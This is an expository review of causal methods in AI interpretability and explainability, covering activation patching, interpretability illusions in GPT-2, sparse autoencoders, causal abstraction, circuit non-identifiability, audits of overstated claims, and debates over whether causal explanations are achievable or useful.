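*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. Activations in some layer may predict refusal very well, even though an earlier layer causes both those activations and the refusal.

The earlier layer is a confounder, as severe illness was in the invented hospital. Suppose an early component E switches on for the half of the prompts that mention weapons, and the model refuses exactly those prompts. A later activation, H, is on in 90% of the prompts with E and 10% of the others. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from activations, would predict refusal from H with 90% accuracy. Yet the researcher could switch H on or off without changing any refusals.

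Adjusting for E would correct the error, but she would have to know which of the millions of numbers in her recordings is E. In the hospital, nobody had written down how ill the patients were, whereas her recordings contain the information without a label.

### Activation patching

She doesn't need to find E if she can set H herself. The usual way to do this is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with famous landmarks:

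1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activations with the stored ones.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

Activation patching tests whether a component affects a model's answer by copying the component's activations from one prompt into the model's run on another. If the answer changes, the component's activations affect it. A common cause can't produce this change, because the patch cuts the component off from its usual causes. For example, if a component H correlates with refusal only because both share a cause, copying H's activations from a refused prompt into an accepted one would not change the answer.

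Patching doesn't show that a component is the only route to the output. Suppose components A and B both switch on for dangerous prompts, and the model refuses if either is on. Copying A's activation from a dangerous prompt into a harmless one makes the model refuse. Copying it from a harmless prompt into a dangerous one has no effect, because B is still on. A researcher who ran only the first experiment might call A "the refusal mechanism", and one who ran only the second might call it irrelevant. If the model refused only when both were on, the first experiment would have no effect and the second would stop the refusal. Joshi and colleagues therefore support a recommendation by Heimersheim and Nanda to patch in both directions.

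Makelov and colleagues also mention that some components are normally inactive but take over when another one changes, so if patching a component has no effect, that doesn't prove the component is unimportant.

A patch copies everything the component holds. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in age and building material as well as in city, and the component may hold information about all three. Researchers deal with this by choosing prompts that differ in only one respect, or by patching only part of a component.

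### Patching a single direction

The activations of a component form a vector, and many researchers think that networks represent features as directions in the space of such vectors. To patch one direction v, a vector of length 1, they use

new activation = old activation + (p_source − p_old) × v

where p is how far an activation extends along v. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

Makelov and colleagues use a network small enough to check by hand to show how this can go wrong. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2 × h2 + h3, which always equals x. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

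| Direction patched | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h1 and h2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Only h3 carries the input to the output, but patching the mixture of h1 and h2 works just as well as patching h3. In ordinary runs, h1 is perfectly correlated with the output because x determines both, but h1 does not affect the output. h2 could affect the output but is always 0. The mixture varies with x because it includes h1, and patching it changes the output because the patch sets h2 to 2, a value h2 never has in ordinary runs. A researcher who tried only the mixture would conclude that it carries the input to the output.

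They then found the same problem in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues had worked out which components do this. Attention heads move information between words. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position to avoid, and heads in later layers copy the other name. The block of neurons in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues attributed no significant role to it.

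Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in this block that would make the model behave as if the two names were swapped. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

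| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus the part with no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, minus the part with no effect | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the block had a much larger effect than patching the whole block, which should be a warning sign. Most of the effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal. They expect such misleading directions to be common, because the next step compresses the block's 3,072 activations into 768 numbers. At least three quarters of the activation dimensions therefore have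 no effect on the output, but they can still vary with the input.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed this kind of search, object to the word "illusion" and consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. In their view, a patch that switches only 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, since their own searches routinely reach much higher rates, such as about 85% in one study. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts the model's preference almost halfway towards the other answer matters even if the answer rarely changes.

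Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects h3, the one genuine direction in the small network. They remove the part of h3's direction that has no effect on the output, patch along the rest, and get 1.8 instead of 5. But the remaining vector is shorter than 1, which shrinks the patch. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would increase the discrepancy, which appears to be an algebra mistake. The corrected calculation gives Makelov and colleagues little support either, because the misleading mixture also gives 5 and so passes the test. With a single output, only one direction has any influence, so removing the ineffective part reduces every patch to that direction. The test needs a larger network to be informative.

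Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the genuine direction and the mixture is artificial in the small network, because describing the same hidden activations in rotated coordinates could make the mixture the genuine direction. They say that in GPT-2, the new coordinates would have to combine activations from separate components.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about purpose. A direction that reliably changes the answer is useful for controlling the model, whatever mechanism it works through, but it misleads someone who wants to know how GPT-2 chooses the name without intervention.

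### Sparse autoencoders

Patching requires a researcher to have some idea of what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for features automatically, and it works as follows:

1. Record the activations at one place in the model while it processes a large amount of text.
2. Train an encoder that turns each activation vector x into a list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero.
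3. Train a decoder at the same time to rebuild x from the latents. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active ones.
4. Read the texts on which each latent is active, and give it a name.

The training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active latents)

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets how much sparsity matters. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, whereas many latents respond to just one. Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's true list of features.

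Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder can give a complete list of a network's features. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in a smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in the second-smallest autoencoder were missing from the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest autoencoder's reconstruction error was higher on inputs where this latent was active (3.29) than on other inputs (2.70).

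The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.7, and a different cut-off would give a different share. But adding latents below it to the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce the error, which suggests that these latents carry information the smaller autoencoder was missing. The error falls slowly as autoencoders get larger. The largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest, and its error was still 42% as large.

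When researchers correlate latents with an output, a missing latent causes the same bias as a missing entry in the concept list. Changing one latent while leaving the rest of the activation alone avoids this bias, as editing an image does.

Larger autoencoders also split features in unhelpful ways. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two must be active at once. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active, and the sparsity penalty favours this. If the network's output depended only on blue, the researcher would find that "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" all matter, and would have to notice that all three are blue.

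To test whether an autoencoder's latents can be broken into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a large one. The second autoencoder split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Overall, it accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

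Joshi and colleagues explain that training can't settle the matter because different sets of latents can reconstruct the activations about equally well and be equally sparse. Good labels don't settle it either, and they cite evidence that automatic scores for labels can be high even on random structure. They prefer methods that use pairs of texts in which known or unknown concepts have changed, because under certain assumptions such pairs make it possible to identify the concepts that vary. But if sentiment and topic always change together, no method can use these pairs to separate them, just as the hospital's data could not separate the portable machine from its marker.

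### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction starts from the other end, with a guess about how the network works. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it first adds the first two. Her small causal model has one variable between the inputs and the output, S = a + b. She then checks it against the network:

1. Choose the activations that might hold S.
2. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and store those activations.
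3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 with the stored activations in place.
4. Make the same swap in the small model, which sets S to 9 and gives 9 + 3 = 12.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many other inputs.

If the chosen activations merely correlated with S, the network would still output 6. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network and the small model agree. According to Wu and colleagues, a score of 100% makes the small model a faithful explanation under the interventions performed, but this is uncommon in practice.

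A researcher who doesn't know which activations to choose can use distributed alignment search, which Wu and colleagues helped to develop. It adjusts directions until the swaps have the predicted effect. Makelov and colleagues used it to find both their misleading direction and their good one in GPT-2. A high score is therefore weaker evidence if the search has optimised for it, and the researcher needs a separate check.

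### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation of a network may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

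"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits in a network trained on XOR, each of which gives all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Interpreting each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate produced an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. The paper also works in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for activations that match them. This search found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

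Some of these competing explanations differ less than they seem to. A neuron that adds two inputs of 0 or 1 has the value 0, 1 or 2. If only 2 counts as "on", the neuron is an AND gate, and if 1 also counts, it is an OR gate. A researcher could avoid this choice by describing the neuron as adding its inputs. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap too. But the 159 mappings included two different algorithms, and the standard score gave no reason to prefer either.

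When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of competing circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

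Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks differ drastically from large language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also ask whether people need a single explanation. Any of the 85 circuits can predict the output on familiar inputs. The choice matters to an engineer who wants to predict the effect of deleting a particular neuron, because the circuits contain different neurons.

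### What evidence each claim needs

Joshi and colleagues think that many disputes of this kind arise because researchers make claims that their methods can't support. They sort claims by the three layers of seeing, doing and imagining, and ask what evidence would fix a single answer. For the model that refuses harmful requests, their argument comes to this:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
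| Refusal is predictable from this layer. | A probe that predicts refusal |
| Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses. | An intervention, valid for the prompts tested |
| Without this component, the model would have accepted this prompt. | A counterfactual for that prompt, with a statement of what stays fixed |
| This is the refusal mechanism. | Evidence that rules out other routes |
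| The model represents refusal along this direction. | Evidence that the direction works on other data, affects little else and fits the rest of the calculation |

A common mistake is to conclude that a direction represents a concept because steering with it changes the model's behavior. Adding a direction to the activations may make a model refuse more often, but the direction may mix several concepts or act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle. They accept that it can be useful, but warn that nobody knows when it will stop working.

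Counterfactuals about a patient are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see whether it refuses. Describing counterfactuals in general as largely unverifiable is therefore perhaps too pessimistic. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To find out what the model would have done if it "hadn't recognised the danger", the researcher has to decide which activations make up that recognition and which others to hold fixed.

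Joshi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, to extract 186 claims from 50 papers and compare the wording of each with the method behind it. About 53% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. Typically, a paper reports a patching result and says that the model "encodes" something. Seven language models repeated the classification with only moderate agreement, and people checked 43 of the claims against the papers. Joshi and colleagues stress that the result concerns wording and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable. A paper that used "the circuit" in its abstract and mentioned other possible circuits later still counted as overstated.

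### An audit of unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers report a good score as if it established a cause, without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. They summarise this as "Validation is not identification." The table gives their main examples.

| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption it doesn't test |
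|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output. | The patch opens no other route, and the components found include every route. |
| Sparse autoencoders | Turning up a feature changes behaviour. | The features are the model's own and don't divide further. |
| Causal abstraction | The small model and the network agree. | The search found a genuine match. |
| Probing with deletion | Deleting what the probe found changes behaviour. | The concept is in one place, and the deletion removed all of it. |

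They first audited ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of method, and one person coded them all. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. The coder judged that none had a full test that could prove an assumption false, though three had a partial one. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, three did so in part, and two kept them apart. Those two, including one by Makelov and colleagues, were critiques of such scores.

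Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Again, no paper had a dedicated section on assumptions. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract, 0.52 for tests of assumptions, 0.43 for substitution and only 0.26 for whether the paper disclosed its assumptions.

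This larger audit can't support the main finding, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, type of method, venue and year. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so the result was bound to be zero out of 30, whatever the main texts contained. Lin and Liu say that this wasn't a full-text audit, but still call the absence of such sections their robust finding. The evidence for it comes from the ten papers that one person read.

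Lin and Liu also argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, since clear statements would have been easy to recognise. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. The coding also seems strict in places. Makelov and colleagues removed the ineffective part of their direction to check whether the patch had opened a dormant route, but Lin and Liu count this as only a partial test.

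The audit is small, but the rule that Lin and Liu propose doesn't depend on it. They want authors who use causal language to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims causation or only association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of how the results would change without it, or a description of what would count against it.
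5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

They borrow this rule from economics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate and others then argue about them. They answer the objection that mechanistic interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that the rule doesn't apply to authors who make no causal claims. They are more concerned that authors would copy standard paragraphs from paper to paper, and suggest that reviewers look for real tests.

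Lin and Liu's own example is the 2023 study of how GPT-2 picks the right name. Under the rule, Wang and colleagues would have had to state that their circuit includes every route by which the model does the task, that patching opens no new routes, and that the preference for one name over the other is the right thing to measure. Readers could then have questioned each assumption. Makelov and colleagues relied on that study, though Lin and Liu give the impression that Makelov's team exposed a failure in it. Makelov's team patched single directions, a narrower technique, and was suspicious of the direction in layer 8 partly because Wang and colleagues had already found that this block contributes little. A researcher who searched the same block without that earlier finding could have listed "patching opens no new routes" among her assumptions and still reported the wrong direction.

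## The case for treating the gaps as research problems, and the case against

Karimi's March 2026 position paper is the most optimistic response to unmeasured confounders and incomplete domain knowledge. He grants that both problems remain, but wants researchers to see them "not as barriers but as opportunities" to improve causal discovery. He supports this with two theorems about what a complete causal model can do and a research programme for getting closer to one.

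### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi reduces requests for explanation to six questions. The table applies these questions to the invented hospital and sorts them into the layers of seeing, doing and imagining.

| Question | In the hospital | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | Why does the classifier flag 74% of patients with fluid? | Seeing |
| What underlying factors generate the data? | What lies behind both the fluid and the choice of machine? | Seeing |
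| How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | What happens if someone erases the marker? | Doing |
| How do its internal mechanisms work? | Which part of the network detects the marker? | Doing |
| Why did it make this decision? | Why did it flag this patient? | Imagining |
| Why would the decision differ for another input? | Would it have flagged her without the fluid? | Imagining |

His sufficiency theorem is that anyone with the true structural causal model can answer all six. For questions about one decision, the analyst infers the outside influences on that case from what happened, changes one equation, and runs the model again with the same influences. Suppose the classifier flagged a patient who had fluid and was X-rayed with the portable machine. The analyst sets fluid to 0 and keeps everything else the same, and the classifier still flags her, so the fluid made no difference to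 the decision.

Sometimes even the true model gives only a probability. Suppose the choice of machine depends on a random number U between 0 and 1. Severely ill patients get the portable machine if U is below 0.9, and other patients get it if U is below 0.1. The analyst asks whether the classifier would have flagged a severely ill patient, X-rayed with the portable machine, if she had been less ill. The analyst knows only that U was below 0.9. In one ninth of such cases U is also below 0.1, so the probability is about 11%.

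By the necessity theorem, a model with any wrong equation, or a wrong distribution of outside influences, will get at least one of the six questions wrong. For example, suppose someone changes the rule so that less ill patients get the portable machine if U is above 0.9. One in ten of them still gets it, and all records and experiments come out the same, but the answer about the severely ill patient changes from 11% to 0%.

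### What the proofs assume

The sufficiency theorem assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders, but its proof seems to work without this assumption. The theorem takes the whole model as given, including the joint distribution of the outside influences. A hidden common cause is a dependence between two of those influences, so anyone who had the model would already know about it. An analyst needs the assumption earlier, when she faces the harder problem of learning the model from data.

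The necessity theorem assumes that any two different models imply different answers to at least one of the six questions. The proof then takes one step, because any model other than the true one must imply a wrong answer to some question. Whether the theorem is interesting therefore depends on the assumption, which is false for structural causal models in general. In the lender example, the score is X + U, where U has a standard deviation of 1. A model with the score X + U/2, where U has a standard deviation of 2, has a different equation and a different distribution for U, but every applicant gets the same score under both models whatever she does. Karimi makes the assumption only for "the model class under consideration", so he could avoid this example by fixing the units of U in advance.

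The theorem is also about someone who wants exact answers to all six questions, and most people have only one. Suppose an analyst believes that 81% of severely ill patients have fluid when the true figure is 80%. Her model is false and gives a slightly wrong answer to the first question, but it correctly shows that fluid has no effect on the flag.

Someone who can choose a model's inputs can answer some questions without a causal model of the world. Karimi lists hidden common causes, reverse causation and feedback loops as reasons why observers can't learn how a model turns inputs into outputs. These are obstacles for someone who has only logs. Choosing the inputs avoids them, for the reason Janzing and colleagues gave.

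### The programme

Karimi doesn't expect anyone to obtain the true model of a large system. He proposes approximate models that are good enough for the question at hand, and divides the work of building them into concept discovery and relation discovery.

Concept discovery means finding the variables. Karimi notes that TCAV, a popular method for measuring how sensitive a network is to a concept, works only for concepts that someone has already defined, so it can't find what he calls the "unknown unknowns". He recommends concept bottleneck models and measurements of causal concept effects as promising directions, but these also normally start from a list that people wrote. These methods could show that an annotator's "green back" is unreliable, but they would not have found the scanner.

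Relation discovery means finding the arrows in the causal graph. Algorithms such as PC become slow when there are many variables, so for large language models Karimi suggests shortcuts such as sparse regressions and rules of thumb from domain knowledge. A sparse regression that omits a concept still has the bias described earlier.

He also wants users to correct the model by asking what would have happened under other conditions and objecting to implausible answers. This should work well for facts about people's own lives. The applicant in the budgeting example could have told the lender that she would spend half of any raise, but a patient is less likely to point out that nobody recorded which machine took her X-ray.

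Karimi's best argument for this work is that causal explanations should last longer than correlational ones, because a change in conditions usually affects only one mechanism. If the hospital started using the portable machine for everybody, the classifier would flag every patient with fluid, and "the classifier flags 74% of patients with fluid" would become false. "The classifier flags images with the marker" would still be true. He accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns, biases or anomalies.

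### An ideal target

Karimi anticipates the complaint that nobody can have the true causal model. He compares that model to the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest error rate that the randomness in the data allows. Nobody has that classifier for a real problem either, yet it defines what researchers are trying to approach.

The comparison fails on the most important point, which is measuring how close a model is to the ideal. Researchers can find out which of two classifiers is closer by counting their errors on new cases, but this doesn't always work for causal models. The lender's rival explanations about savings and debts would predict the next million applications equally well, and only an intervention could show which is closer to the truth. So the true causal model can serve as a practical target where someone can run experiments, but elsewhere it is an ideal and researchers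 can't measure how far they are from it.

He also admits that he seems to replace the hard problem of explaining AI with the equally hard problem of causal discovery. He replies that researchers do better to face that problem openly than to invent another method with no way to tell whether it works. This seems right, and the previous section gave some support for it, since researchers can't dispute an assumption that nobody has stated.

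His own example shows that a causal view isn't enough, though. LIME varies the inputs independently around one case and fits a simple linear model to the results. Karimi says a causal view immediately reveals what is wrong with this, because LIME ignores how the inputs cause one another and creates combinations that don't occur in reality. That is a defect when predicting what will happen to an applicant, but Janzing and colleagues recommend intervening on inputs independently to learn what the function does. Whether LIME's method is a mistake therefore depends on which question it was meant to answer.

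### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) base their whole position in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* on that point. Their diagnosis of the problem differs from Karimi's, but the paper isn't a reply to Karimi, since it was published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

Bordt and colleagues treat explanation methods as statistics of functions. Just as a mean reduces thousands of incomes to one number, an explanation method takes a function, a distribution of inputs and perhaps one case, and returns a few numbers. Shapley values fit this description, and so do error rates and measures of fairness. In their view, a statistic has an "interpretation" if it makes an intuitive question precise and the link between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would change the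 decision, pass this test. Feature importance scores fail it, because many methods are meant to show which features matter and they often disagree. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which gave people good reason to think they had captured the idea.

Karimi traces the disagreement to researchers' failure to look for the true causal model. The earlier example with the output 2A + 3B suggests that this isn't the only cause. Everything in that example was known, including the common cause of A and B, yet intervention and conditioning still gave A different amounts of credit. Karimi could correctly reply that the causal model shows what each number measures, but researchers can't use the model to decide which question to ask.

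The statistical view leaves a gap because applicants usually want to act on counterfactual explanations, which have a clear meaning only as descriptions of a function. Karimi points out that someone who earns a degree also gets older and probably better paid, so advice that treats the fields on the form as separate can fail. Bordt and colleagues would agree that such advice goes beyond the statistic, since they list reading explanations as causes in the real world among the common errors, but the applicant still needs an answer. A statistician who wanted to know whether a drug works would compare two averages and also ask who got the drug and why. If explaining AI is applied statistics, it should address confounding too.

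### Explanations too long to read

Even if somebody found the true model, people might not be able to understand it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that when a system performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both understandable to people and completely faithful.

By complete faithfulness they mean that a fixed program can use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. They don't try to define "understandable". They use the weaker requirement that the explanation be short, since people can't take in an extremely long one. The complexity of the right answer y to an input x is its Kolmogorov complexity, C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. For every input and output,

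−log Q(y | x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the system gives to y, |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the most bits any character needs, and c is a constant that is the same for all systems.

Anyone with the explanation can compute the probability the system assigns to each answer, and can then specify the right one with a code of about −log Q(y | x) bits. The inequality holds because the explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, and therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. If y is complex and the system predicts it well, the code is short, so the explanation must be long.

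How much this rules out depends on the case. A program that prints "approve" is only a few characters long, whatever the loan form contains. C is therefore always small for a yes-or-no decision, and the inequality puts no useful limit on an explanation of a single decision. For a chatbot's reply, C can't be much larger than the reply itself.

The same reasoning is stronger when applied to many decisions together. Suppose that no program shorter than 60,000 bits can produce the right decisions for 100,000 loan forms, and that a model predicts those decisions with errors that take 10,000 bits to correct. A complete description of the model then needs roughly 50,000 bits. At seven bits per character, that is about 7,000 characters, or a few pages, which a determined person could read.

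For language and images the number is probably vastly larger, but nobody can calculate it. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this and rely on the observation that computers wrote poor text until very large models arrived. Their proof also covers only completely faithful explanations. Nobody has proved that an explanation that is right 99% of the time must be long.

Karimi's sufficiency theorem still holds after this result, but it becomes less useful. Engineers already have the true causal model of a network's computation, as the previous section explained, and they still can't follow it. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts that matter for the application, which is close to Karimi's advice to build approximate models at a level the user can follow. They also recommend that regulators assume explanations will always be incomplete. An organisation that needs complete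 faithfulness could instead deploy a simple model and accept worse performance.

### Testing the system instead of explaining it

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would give up on explaining black-box models to end users. Karimi is one of the paper's 49 authors, so the two positions can't be entirely opposed. Both tie explanation to what would stay true if someone intervened. But Afroogh and colleagues warn that every causal claim depends on assumptions about confounders, measurement and the type of model, and on an experiment or something like one. They write that these conditions are "often nontrivial to meet" in deep learning. In their view, causal techniques set a higher standard but don't "fix" the field, and most current explanations are at best hints to follow up.

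In one of their examples, a lending model may use age only to remove age-related differences from other figures on the form, such as salary. An importance tool will then correctly report that age matters to the model, although age itself doesn't predict whether people repay. Age plays the same role here as the shop discount in the case of ice cream and drownings.

They also cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the clinicians used a biased AI system that gave explanations, and the explanations didn't help them notice the bias. This is good evidence against the explanations in the study, but it doesn't show how the clinicians would do with a tested causal explanation.

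They also make a more abstract argument, which is less convincing. They say that if a simplified stand-in for a black-box model matches it completely, nobody needs the stand-in, and if it doesn't, someone needs another model to explain the relation between the two, and so on without end. But an approximation doesn't need a further explanation if people know how large its errors are.

Their alternative is for experts to verify and certify how well a system performs. They compare this with acetaminophen, which patients have used safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a randomised trial decides by chance who gets a drug, which deals with hidden common causes even if nobody has thought of them. Checking a classifier's accuracy against hospital records doesn't deal with them. The hip-fracture model would have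 passed such a check with an AUC of 0.78, but it was close to guessing once Badgeley and colleagues matched the patients on the hospital variables as well. Verification would have to include tests under changed conditions, and whoever designs them has to know which conditions to change. Certification also doesn't show a rejected applicant what to do next.

### Which gaps can close

Whether a gap is a research opportunity depends on what it would take to close it, and more data of the same kind wouldn't close most of them.

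| Gap | Can more records close it? | What else can? |
|---|---|---|
| A concept that someone has thought of but nobody has labelled | Yes, if someone adds the labels | |
| The direction of an arrow | Usually not | An expert or a small experiment |
| A hidden cause of a concept and a model's output | No | Rerunning the model on edited inputs |
| A hidden cause of two facts about people | No | A randomised trial, or recording the cause |
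| What would have happened to one particular person | No | Trials can narrow the range but rarely close it |
| A factor that nobody has thought of | No | Experiments can cancel its influence without naming it |

More records reduce sampling error. The margin of error on the lender's 50-point gap between people with and without steady jobs is about 1.7 points either way with 10,000 applicants and 0.17 with a million. But the bounds that allow for any hidden cause stay 100 points wide.

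To find out whether clearing debts leads to savings, the lender could choose 40 applicants with debts and pay off the debts of 20 of them, picked at random. If freedom from debt leads to savings, about 16 of those 20 should later have savings, compared with about 4 of the others. If it doesn't, about 4 in each group should. Experiments like this are possible, though they are expensive and slow, and some would be unethical.

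Records can sometimes show that a hidden cause exists, even if they can't be used to remove its influence. Like Kaltenpoth, Karlsson and Krijthe look for mechanisms that seem to depend on one another. Their test, in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, uses data from several sources, such as different hospitals. It can refute the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, but passing it doesn't prove the assumption, because some hidden causes may leave no such trace.

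Engineers can rerun a model but not a person's life, so the case for treating the gaps as opportunities is strongest for explanations of models and weakest for advice to people and claims about the world behind the data. Karimi sees the gaps as opportunities to improve causal discovery, but better algorithms for analysing records would help least with the gaps that records can't close. His suggestion that users and analysts should intervene and correct the model deserves more emphasis.

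### What progress would look like

Researchers test a classifier by holding back some labelled cases and counting its errors on them. They can test a causal explanation by holding back some interventions. Whoever offers the explanation predicts how each intervention will change the output, and somebody else then carries out the interventions and compares the results with the predictions. The restaurant reviews in CEBaB make this possible for text, and patching makes it possible inside a network. Such a test could also count against Karimi's thesis. If explanations built on causal graphs can't predict the effect of new edits better than a crude baseline, such as the output for a different review, then the graphs add little.

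Methods meant to detect missing variables need a control like the one Blöbaum and colleagues used. A useful method would flag missing variables clearly more often after researchers removed a known common cause from the data, but FCI did not.

Evaluating advice to applicants requires both the share of people who received advice and the share of those for whom it worked, because either figure alone is easy to inflate. So far both figures come from simulations. A lender could measure them with real applicants by giving advice to a randomly chosen group and following them until their next application.

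Theorists can also work on one of the open questions on Karimi's list, whether anyone can bound how much errors in causal discovery affect the explanations built from it. For a linear model, the formula for omitted concepts already does something similar for a missing variable. A comparable result for neural networks would let analysts calculate how wrong an explanation could be if one arrow were missing from the causal graph, and authors could publish that figure with the assumptions that Lin and Liu want them to disclose.

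None of these measures shows whether an explanation helps the people who receive it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, complain that people often produce explanations and then discard them without acting on them. The study of clinicians suggests a way to check whether explanations help. Researchers could give some doctors a system's output alone, others the output with an ordinary importance chart, and others the output with a causal explanation that had passed the tests above. They could include cases in which the system relies on the scanner and count how many doctors in each group overrule the system.
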